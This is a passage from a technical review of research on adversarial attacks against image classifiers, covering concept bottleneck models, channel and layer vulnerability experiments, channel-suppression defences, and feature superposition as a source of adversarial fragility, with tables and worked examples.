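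In sequential training, g learns the concepts first and f then learns to use them. In joint training, both learn together. Joint training gives better class predictions, but Sinha and colleagues found that it makes the concepts easier to attack. They attribute this to joint training encouraging spurious links between concepts and classes. This is plausible because Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier found that concept scores can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the named concept.

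Later papers report mixed results on whether the bottleneck helps or harms. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tested a bottleneck model and a standard one on bird pictures from an image generator. The bottleneck model was more robust to attacks on the generator's latent space but less robust to attacks in concept space. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) attacked the concept layer itself and found standard models highly vulnerable, although adding a training penalty for unstable concepts helped a great deal with little loss of accuracy. Changing the concept scores directly requires access to the model's internals, so that result is more informative about how the model uses its concepts than about the danger from an altered photograph. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists six weaknesses, including leaked information and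 poor robustness, and finds no architecture that addresses them all.

Concept scores can be unreliable even when no one is attacking the model. A model may correctly report a red wing because it has detected some other part of a bird that usually has red wings. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to a region that people have marked in the training images. During training, the method removes either that region or a control region, and encourages the concept score to fall more when the marked region is removed. On six datasets, this raised a measure of concept trustworthiness by 8.6 to 42.2 points over the best earlier method for each. The evidence is then more likely to come from the right place, but the method can't guarantee that it is what a person would see there, since a faint non-robust pattern could lie within the marked wing.

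### Do the findings hold for ordinary networks?

All these designs change the network to make it readable, but some change it far more than others. A sparse final layer leaves every earlier layer unchanged. A BagNet keeps most of the ResNet-50 architecture but learns new filters under a severe restriction. A linearly gated network learns two sets of weights from scratch and selects its paths by a different rule.

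The case that findings from a modified network apply to the original is strongest when the modification is small. Wong and colleagues also studied a language model that developers had adjusted so that it would not treat mentions of identity groups as signs of a toxic comment. Using the sparse layer, they found that the model now treated these mentions as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences changed the sparse model's answer to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time. To test whether the original model had the same problem, they gave it the same sentences, and it labeled them "non-toxic" 62.2% of the time. The problem would have been hard to find by inspecting the original model's own final layer.

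Brendel and Bethge ran a comparable test for images. They used BagNet heatmaps to choose the 100 most important 8 × 8 pixel squares, about 13% of the image, then masked them and showed the image to an ordinary network. A lower probability for the network's original answer after masking means the heatmap found areas that mattered more. DeepLIFT was the best of the four standard methods they compared, all of which had access to the ordinary network's internals.

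| Ordinary network | Probability left after masking by BagNet-17 | Probability left after masking by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

BagNets and ordinary networks thus depend on many of the same parts of an image. They may still respond to different features there, since a heatmap that only located the object accurately would also score well on this test.

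How closely a BagNet resembles an ordinary network also depends on the ordinary network. The 33-pixel BagNet's logits correlated with VGG-16's at 0.88. In VGG-16, the effect of masking several distant parts of an image together was nearly the sum of the effects of masking each part alone, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern, so conclusions from BagNets apply to them less well.

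The claims made for linearly gated networks go further than the evidence. These networks have different weights and gates from the ReLU networks they are meant to explain, so an explanation can be faithful to the gated network and wrong about the original. Lakshminarayanan and Singh nevertheless call the design a rearrangement of the computations in a ReLU network, and the 2022 paper argues that its explanations are therefore faithful. Lorik and colleagues are more careful. They call the design a "faithful surrogate" because its accuracy and training are similar to those of a ReLU network, but they present the idea that ReLU networks learn features in the same way as a hypothesis.

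The main comparison used points on a circle and a target that varied slowly on one half and quickly on the other. Early in training, both the linearly gated and the ReLU networks opened more paths for the slow half. On CIFAR-10, a small gated network performed about as well as its ReLU counterpart (73.2% against 72.2%). With the 110-layer ResNet, the gated version reached 89% and the ordinary one 94%, so gated networks are a less convincing stand-in for the networks people actually use.

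The findings about adversarial training and gates could be checked more directly in an ordinary ReLU network. Its gates have no simple geometric description, but researchers can record which ones are open for a clean image and for its attacked version, and the formula for counting shared paths still applies.

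## Finding the channels and layers that carry an attack

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, test which channels of an ordinary convolutional network carry the damage from an attack. They copy a few channels from the network's run on the attacked image into its run on the clean image and check whether the answer changes. Other researchers have looked for vulnerable layers, or have tried to make networks robust by suppressing the channels they suspect are vulnerable. In most of this work, a feature is a channel.

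### Swapping channels between two runs

Coppola and Lee call their method Adversarial Intervention. It splits the network g at the layer under study. The first part, g_A, runs from the image to that layer's output, and the second part, g_B, runs from there to the logits. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the clean image x and save the layer's output, h = g_A(x), and the logits, g_B(h).
2. Attack x to get x′, and save h′ = g_A(x′).
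3. Choose a set Φ of γ channels, and build a mixed output with the attacked values in those channels and the clean values in all the others.
4. Run g_B on the mixed output, and compare the logits and the label with the clean ones.

In symbols, the mixed output is

h^Φ = m · h + (1 − m) · h′

where m is 0 for the channels in Φ and 1 for the rest. The same procedure works for any unit that an experimenter can overwrite, including the entries of a learned dictionary. Two averages over the test images measure the damage:

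effect on logits = average of ‖g_B(h) − g_B(h^Φ)‖₂

effect on accuracy = 1 − share of images that keep the correct label

Coppola and Lee use only images that the network classifies correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. They score a single channel by averaging the effects of all the sets of γ channels that contain it. A layer with 16 channels has 560 sets of three, and each channel belongs to 105 of them.

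An invented layer with four channels shows how the averaging works. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2.0 on some image. Swapping in the attacked values lowers this margin by 1.5 for channel 1, 0.8 for channel 2, 0.2 for channel 3 and 0.1 for channel 4, and the effects simply add up. For sets of two, the results are:

| Channels swapped | Fall in margin | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
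| 1 and 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Only the first pair causes an error. Each channel's score is the average over the three pairs that contain it, which is 1.87 for channel 1 and 0.93 for channel 4. Channel 1 alone does 15 times as much damage as channel 4 alone, but its score is only twice as high because channel 4's score includes the damage done by its partners. Coppola and Lee acknowledge that larger sets make the differences between channels even harder to see.

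They applied the method to the first convolutional layer of three networks, all trained without defences. The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs. It reduced all three networks' accuracy to zero.

| Data | Network | Channels in first layer | Clean accuracy | Damage from the worst sets |
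|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 3s and 7s | Small convolutional network | 16 | 98.92% | 7 channels: more than 70 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 92.27% | 1 channel: up to 19 points; 3 channels: 98 points |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 96.07% | 4 channels: more than 50 points |

On CIFAR-10, three of the 16 channels were enough to cause nearly all the errors, even with the other 13 kept at their clean values. Most other groups of three caused few errors. The channels that did the most damage in groups of three also did the most damage alone, and the ranking stayed fairly stable as the groups grew.

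Coppola and Lee tried sets of every size on CIFAR-10, so their data also cover the reverse intervention, in which clean values are restored in an attacked network. Restoring three channels, for example, is the same as swapping the attacked values of the other 13 into a clean network. They don't report the reverse case separately, but when they swapped seven of the 16 channels, most sets did serious damage and a few did almost none.

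The experiment can't show that the vulnerability begins in the first layer. An attack can only affect the output through that layer, so some of the layer's channels will carry the attack's effect even if a later layer turns a harmless change into an error.

### Why some channels matter more

To see whether the result depended on the attack, Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two others. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest L2 change that causes an error. HopSkipJump also seeks a small change but uses only the network's predicted labels. Both fooled the network on more than 98% of the images. Swapping three channels had little effect on accuracy, which dropped substantially only when nearly all 16 channels were swapped. Sets of channels that moved the logits most under one attack also tended to move them most under the others.

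Coppola and Lee infer that the two other attacks spread their effect over more channels. A simpler explanation could be that the channels play the same part in all three attacks, which differ only in how far they push the image. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the point where the label flips, so cleaning one or two channels may be enough to restore the correct label. Auto-PGD uses its whole budget and can push an image well beyond that point.

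The shared ranking may also have little to do with attacks in particular. If later layers respond strongly to a channel, any disturbance to it will move the logits, whether or not an attack caused it. Repeating the swap with random noise of the same size would show how much of the ranking is specific to attacks.

Coppola and Lee found that channels ranked as more vulnerable tended to have filters with a larger L2 norm, and suggest that larger weights amplify the perturbation more. This can't be the whole explanation for a ResNet-20, whose standard design follows the first layer with batch normalisation. If every weight in a filter doubled, the channel's standard deviation would double too, and the normalisation would cancel the increase. The correlation also rests on few filters, because the plots count each channel 15 times, once for every set size. Coppola and Lee say it needs testing on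 more networks.

### Scoring layers with generated pictures

Comparing layers requires a different tool, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduces one called InterpretGAN. It trains a generator for each layer, which is a network that turns the layer's activations back into a picture. The generator is trained to make pictures that a second network judges to look like real training images and that the classifier labels the same as the original.

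After an attack, they generate a picture from each layer's activations, feed it back into the classifier, and record how often the answer is correct. The score for layer i is the accuracy lost since the layer before:

vulnerability(i) = accuracy(i − 1) − accuracy(i)

with accuracy(0) set to 100%. The reasoning is that a natural-looking picture leaves out any part of the perturbation that would take effect only in later layers, so the remaining errors come from damage done up to layer i. The scores for an MNIST network, under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3, were:

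| Layer | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: vulnerability | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
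| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In the ordinary network, the first two layers account for 73.7 of the 96.5 points lost. But the tool may overstate their share. The generators are networks trained without attacks, and the one for the first layer processes activations that are still close to raw pixels. A perturbation that fools the classifier might also fool this generator, and the score would then attribute the generator's error to the layer.

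Zheng and colleagues then tested part of the diagnosis by changing the architecture. Two of the high-scoring layers, convolutions 2 and 4, contain max-pooling. The attack had changed which value was largest in 40.9% of the windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. They replaced max-pooling with average pooling and trained both versions adversarially. Under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy on MNIST rose from 81.98% to 87.48%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 45.69% to 47.09% for VGG-16 and from 51.65% to 52.59% for a WideResNet.

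The gains on photographs are small, and Zheng and colleagues did not check them with AutoAttack. Their explanation, that average pooling loses less information, is also doubtful, because both kinds of pooling replace four numbers with one. It may matter more that an attacker can raise a maximum by raising one value, but has to raise all four to raise their average as much.

### Retraining some layers and freezing the rest

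Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, instead look for the layers that need adversarial training. They divide a network into six modules and train it normally. They then reset some modules to random weights and retrain only those adversarially, with the others frozen. They also do the reverse, starting from a robust network and retraining some modules on clean images. They use two VGG networks and two ResNets, and test the retrained networks with 200 steps of PGD.

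On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if the most recent training of its early layers was adversarial. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness, with little effect on clean accuracy. In a ResNet-18, the benefit of retraining more layers levelled off after the first seven. The first layer brought the largest gain, but gains accumulated across layers and no single layer was decisive.

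Later modules mattered more on Imagenette, whose images are larger, and the middle modules also mattered a lot on the full ImageNet. Siddiqui and Breuel nevertheless conclude that retraining only the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. Their results support this better for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, where they tested only a ResNet-50 trained with a fast, one-step attack.

Walter and colleagues found that retraining only the batch normalisation layers can make an ordinary network moderately robust. Those layers sit throughout the network, so retraining them also changed how strongly the early channels contributed. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding is compatible with the conclusion if the early layers have to change but many of their filters can stay.

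A repair can succeed even if the fault is in another layer. Repairing a layer near the input protects everything after it, because later layers can use only what the earlier ones pass on. For the same reason, a repair near the output may be unable to correct errors that began earlier. A retraining experiment would therefore favour the early layers even if the later ones added considerable vulnerability of their own.

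### Sorting channels by adding noise

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, worked at the other end of the network. They sorted the channels of the last convolutional layer into robust and non-robust ones, mainly in networks that had already been through adversarial training. For each image, they add random noise to every channel k and adjust its standard deviation σ_k to minimise

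cross-entropy with the noise + β · ½ Σ [ s_k²/σ_k² + log(σ_k²/s_k²) − 1 ]

Here s_k is the channel's natural spread and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is low when the network still gives the correct answer. The second is zero when the noise matches the natural spread, and grows as they move apart. The method is called an information bottleneck because the noise limits how much information each channel can pass on. A channel counts as robust if the variance of its fitted noise exceeds the largest natural variance in the layer.

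To test the separation, Kim, Lee and Ro set one group of channels to zero and let the network answer from the other. They chose the groups using the clean image and kept them for the attacked versions. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, the accuracies were:

| Images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
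| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

The accuracies in the middle column are too high to come from the network alone, which classifies only 79.73% of clean images correctly with all its channels. The fit uses the correct label, so the choice of channels contains information about that label. Once σ_k exceeds s_k, the second term of the formula pushes it back down. When the fit settles at a minimum, σ_k can stay above s_k only if extra noise in that channel lowers the loss for the correct label. The method therefore selects channels partly because disturbing them favours the correct label on that particular image. A defender couldn't use it, because they wouldn't know the label.

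Kim, Lee and Ro also fitted the noise to attacked images. The non-robust channels alone gave the attacker's label for 93.43% of the successful PGD attacks, which they take as evidence that these channels are the main cause of adversarial examples. This evidence has the same problem, because removing the channels that help the correct label tends to leave those that favour the wrong one.

Another of their experiments counts against a clean separation between robust and non-robust channels. They built an attack that increases the gradients of the non-robust channels, and it reduced the VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%. Aimed at the robust channels instead, the attack reduced accuracy to 35.9%. For a WideResNet trained on SVHN, the two figures were 13.4% and 15.6%. If the non-robust channels were the source of the vulnerability, attacking the robust channels should have done much less damage.

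### Do the methods agree?

Of these methods, only the generated pictures and the retraining compare the vulnerability of layers at different depths. On small images, both point to the early layers. The swapping experiment is consistent with this but examined only the first layer, and the noise experiment examined only the last convolutional layer.

The two studies that compare layers differ on what an attack does in deeper layers. In the pictures that Zheng and colleagues generated, an attacked 0 gradually turned into a 6 that reused most of the original strokes, as if the attack had replaced one digit's features with another's. Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the activations in two dimensions. By the last block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the activations of attacked and clean images formed almost separate clusters, which suggests that the attack had produced combinations of features that no ordinary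 image produces. The two sets of activations overlapped closely only in adversarially trained networks.

The generated pictures are weak evidence on this question, because the generator was trained to produce realistic digits from clean activations and will tend to produce them from strange activations too. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but Siddiqui and Breuel got similar results with three plotting methods and on two datasets, so their account is the better supported of the two.

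### Turning down the suspect channels

If a few channels carry most of the damage, a network might become robust by ignoring them. Two early methods cut activations regardless of what they contribute to the answer. One keeps only the largest values in each layer, and the other drops values at random, with small values more likely to be dropped. Most of their apparent robustness was gradient masking. In tests by Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), reported in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, the first method's accuracy fell from 50.72% under ordinary PGD to 16.72% under an adapted attack, and the second's fell from 46.35% to 19.98%.

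Bai and colleagues wanted to suppress channels according to their importance for each class. They had noticed that attacked images activate channels more evenly than clean images do, and activate many channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training reduced this difference but did not remove it. They call the rarely active channels non-robust, but the evidence shows only that the activity of these channels changes under attack, not that they cause the errors.

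Their module, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), works as follows:

1. Average each channel over the image, which gives one number per channel.
2. Feed these numbers to a small linear classifier, which has one weight for each combination of channel and class.
3. During training, take the weights for the correct class. At test time, take those for the class that the small classifier predicts.
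4. Multiply each channel by its weight, and pass the result to the next layer.

The network and the small classifier learn together on attacked images, and a parameter sets how much the small classifier's loss counts.

Step 3 is the weak point because the module makes the network's answer more decisive, whether that answer is right or wrong. Take an invented example with three channels, whose weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for "cat" and 0.2, 1.1 and 0.4 for "dog". A clean image of a cat produces activations of 2, 1 and 1, so "cat" scores 2.4 and "dog" 1.9. The module applies the cat weights and passes on 1.8, 0.1 and 0.5, which suppresses the second channel, the one that most favors "dog". If an attack shifts the activations to 1.6, 1.6 and 1, "dog" scores 2.48 and "cat" 2.10. The module then applies the dog weights and passes on 0.32, 1.76 and 0.4, which suppresses the first channel, the best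 remaining evidence for "cat".

Bai and colleagues added CAS to standard adversarial training and to two variants. TRADES also trains the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version, and MART puts extra weight on misclassified images. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at the end of training:

| Training method | PGD, 20 steps, without → with CAS | Carlini–Wagner, without → with CAS | AutoAttack, without → with CAS |
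|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.50% → 48.88% | 48.97% → 53.33% | 41.90% → 44.74% |
| TRADES | 52.80% → 55.99% | 50.90% → 67.17% | 47.46% → 48.38% |
| MART | 52.67% → 54.37% | 49.44% → 63.16% | 45.45% → 46.39% |

The PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks targeted the combined loss of the network and the module, so they were adapted to the defence. Even so, a gain of 16 points for TRADES under Carlini–Wagner shrinks to 0.9 points under AutoAttack. When Bai and colleagues compared the best network from each training run instead of the last, the gains under AutoAttack were between 0.1 and 1.4 points.

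The gap was even larger for an attack that uses no gradients. With standard training, CAS raised accuracy under this attack from 45.05% to 83.32%, close to the clean accuracy of 86.79%, although AutoAttack reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 44.74%. Bai and colleagues explain that CAS widens the margins between classes, which makes attacks based on those margins less likely to succeed, and they conclude that the improvement is real. However, their AutoAttack results support a small improvement at most, and the rest comes from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

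### Recalibration and later tests

Other groups kept the idea but changed how the module treats channels. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) multiply each channel by a number that depends on its relevance to the prediction. They had observed that adversarial training strengthens the channels that support the correct label and weakens those that count against it, and they wanted to increase this effect.

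Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object that suppressing suspect activations throws away the useful information they still contain. Their module first separates the activations into robust ones, which help the network answer correctly, and non-robust ones, which lead to errors under attack. A small network then adjusts the non-robust activations to recover whatever is useful in them. They report that this improves the robustness of existing adversarial training methods by up to 8.57%. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) presents a related method that scales each activation separately, on the grounds that a single factor for a whole channel is too coarse.

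*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these modules, using the original code and recommended settings, on 18 combinations of two architectures, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for three of these combinations, all with standard adversarial training, and counts how often each module beat the same network without it.

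| Module | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Better than no module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.28% | 48.18% | 23.70% | – |
| CAS | 43.40% | 46.62% | 22.37% | 0 of 18 |
| CIFS | 43.65% | 46.59% | 22.63% | 0 of 18 |
| Separation and recalibration | 45.92% | 48.80% | 22.28% | 14 of 18 |
| Amplification and attenuation | 47.28% | 51.62% | 27.68% | 18 of 18 |

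CAS and CIFS made the networks slightly less robust in every combination. Separation and recalibration usually helped, but by no more than 1.7 points, and it lowered accuracy by up to 1.8 points in the four combinations where it didn't help. It also adds 1.26 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity rather than from treating non-robust activations differently.

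Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module in the last row, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their results for CAS also contradict the small gains Bai and colleagues measured with the same attack. Neither set of results shows a large benefit, and differences in training could explain a gap of this size.

Their own module scales channels down by moderate amounts. During training it also produces a version with the channels scaled up, and the network learns to do better with the first version than with the second. To see whether switching channels off would work as well, Gonçalves and colleagues used the mask with which the module divides the channels into two groups for each image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared these treatments:

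| Treatment | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module disabled | 85.11% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Masked channels switched off | 85.04% | 48.27% | 46.55% |
| All other channels switched off | 32.40% | 19.26% | 15.13% |
| Channels scaled down as designed | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

Switching off the masked channels had almost no effect, whereas doing the same to the others ruined the network. Scaling gained 8 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. With its module disabled, the network was still 2.4 points better than one trained without the module. Most of the benefit under AutoAttack therefore seems to come from the module's effect on training, and little from reweighting channels during an attack.

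These results are compatible with the swapping experiment because Coppola and Lee held the attack fixed and varied the channels that carried it. If a defender switches those channels off, the attacker can search again on the altered network and use other channels. A direct test would switch off the three worst channels of Coppola and Lee's ResNet-20, attack the network again, and compare the result with switching off three channels at random. The experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues only approximates this test, because their masks come from training instead of from an intervention.

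Modules tend to do best under PGD when placed after a network's last block, but most of this apparent advantage disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the results conflict less with the evidence for early layers than they first seem to. Bai and colleagues got their best results under PGD by placing CAS after the last block of a ResNet-18 (48.88%, compared with 40.26% after the second). Gonçalves and colleagues also prefer the last block, where their module scored 57.01% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 49.48% after the first. Under AutoAttack, however, the two positions scored 47.28% and 47.02%. In the WideResNet, the second block was 3 points worse than the third under PGD but did as well under AutoAttack, at 51.69% and 51.62%. Position still matters, because some other positions were clearly worse under both attacks.

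## Interference between features that share dimensions

Many channels in a vision network respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that the network's features may be directions across channels rather than individual channels. Methods that score or suppress channels treat each one as a separate unit. If features are directions, an attack on one feature would also disturb others that share its channels, and switching off a channel would damage several features at once. If so, the overlap between directions would make the network fragile, regardless of which features they represent.

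### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the smallest networks in which this can happen. A network that needs five features in a layer of two numbers must either drop three of them or store all five in superposition, with directions that overlap. The cost of the overlap appears when a later layer reads a feature back. To read feature i, the later layer takes the dot product of the activation vector h with the direction vᵢ. If h is the sum a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M and every direction has length 1, the result is

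vᵢ · h = aᵢ + sum over j ≠ i of aⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the strength of feature i. The rest is interference from every other active feature, each of which adds its own strength times the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature i's.

Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The cosine is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, although all four are off. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31 readings. This works as long as features are seldom active together.

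Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were often active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

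The paper's argument about adversarial examples is short. Without superposition, the weights that link the inputs to the first rebuilt feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only one input affects it. With superposition they are more like

(1, c, −c, c, …)

where c is a small overlap. An attacker can now shift the first feature by changing all the other inputs a little. If 1,000 other features each overlap with it by 0.03, and the attacker moves each by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the reading shifts by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.6. This is the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues applied to features instead of pixels, with a reason for the small weights added. The network has them because it stores more features than would otherwise fit. More training data would not remove them, since superposition remains the best solution for sparse features however much data there is.

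To test this, Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were nearly always off, a problem called gradient masking, so they calculated the best attack from the weights instead. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. However, they had increased superposition by making the features rarer, which also changes the inputs. They wrote that they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

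### Four classes in two dimensions

A small invented classifier shows the mechanism. It receives four numbers, one for each class, and should name the class with the largest number. It stores the four numbers as a point in only two dimensions, using one direction for each class: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The score for each class is the dot product of its direction with the stored point.

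The input (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.1) belongs to class 1. Its stored point is (0.6 − 0, 0.4 − 0.1), or (0.6, 0.3), so class 1 scores 0.6 and class 2 scores 0.3. An attacker adds (−0.08, +0.08, +0.08, −0.08) to the input.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input before the attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Input after the attack | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Score in two dimensions, before | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
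| Score in two dimensions, after | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

Class 1 still has the largest input, so it is still the correct answer, but the classifier now answers class 2. The attacker changed the inputs for classes 3 and 4, which seem irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. Raising the class 3 input moves the stored point away from class 1, because the two classes have opposite directions, and lowering the class 4 input moves it towards class 2.

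With four dimensions, the classifier could give every class its own perpendicular direction. The scores would then equal the inputs, and the same attack would leave class 1 ahead by 0.52 to 0.48.

### Deriving the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack for any network of this form. An encoder W turns the input x into the stored vector h = Wx, and the score for class c is w_c · h. A change δ moves the stored vector by Wδ, so the margin of class k over class j changes by

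(w_k − w_j) · Wδ = δ · g, where g = Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The dot product of two vectors is largest when they point the same way. Under an L2 budget ε, the best attack is therefore

δ* = ε g / ‖g‖

and input i changes in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the direction in which the encoder stores that input. In the four-class example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, +1, +1 and −1, which is exactly the pattern of the attack above. With four perpendicular directions the products are −1, +1, 0 and 0, so classes 3 and 4 drop out. The formula considers only two classes at a time, and with more classes a third may overtake both.

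In this example, whether overlap makes the answer easier to flip depends on how the change is measured. Under an L∞ budget, the overlapping two-dimensional network is easier to flip, since it needs a change of just over 0.075 per input, whereas the four-dimensional network needs 0.1. In L2 length, the overlapping network is slightly harder to flip, at 0.15 compared with 0.14. The two networks also differ in whether the flip is a mistake. With perpendicular directions, the scores equal the inputs, so the answer changes only when class 2's input has become the largest, but with overlapping directions it can change before that.

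### A synthetic task with known answers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on a larger version of this task. The input consists of k groups of numbers, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes k scores from them. The researchers could recompute the true class by addition after every attack and discard any attack that had changed it, a check that would require a human judge if the inputs were photographs.

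They compared PGD's changes to the formula using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes it was about zero. Adding a ReLU to the scores hardly affected the two larger networks. Attacks without direct access to gradients also resembled the formula, though less closely. In the largest network, the similarity was 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for one that searches at random using only the scores.

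This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because in a linear network g is the gradient of the margin. A competent gradient attack will follow it whether or not the directions overlap.

An independent replication, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, makes the limitation visible. Its targeted attacks matched the formula even in networks with enough dimensions for every class, where they failed to produce errors. The replication also used a stricter baseline. Most random changes don't fool the network, so it is unsurprising that they look unlike an attack. The replicators therefore compared PGD with random changes that did succeed:

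| Classes | Dimensions | PGD, original study | PGD, replication | Random changes | Random changes that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

In two dimensions, any change that fools the network looks much like the optimal one, because there are few ways to cross the boundary. PGD still matches the formula much better. The replicators think their own PGD figures are higher because they let the attack continue after the first wrong answer.

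The better evidence for superposition comes from changing the amount of compression. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell steeply, and the replication found the same trend:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
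|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The figures differ partly because the replicators trained for longer and ran the attack with random starting points and restarts, which the paper describes but the released code omits. The replication found no consistent benefit from extra dimensions when the ratio stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that extra dimensions do help in this case, but the first row of their own results shows the opposite.

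Each step down a column adds classes as well as overlap, and more classes give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. Comparing five classes in five dimensions with six classes in two dimensions nearly removes this problem. Robust accuracy was 92.0% in the first case and 31.0% in the second, and the replication found 97.3% and 50.4%. These gaps are too large for one extra class to explain.

In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

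In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley trained an MNIST network with two branches that share the same 128 units and final layer and differ only in compression. One branch passes the units directly to the final layer. The other compresses them to two dimensions and reconstructs them first. The compressed branch was nearly as accurate, at 94.34% compared with 95.81%, even though it represented almost 40 active features in two dimensions.

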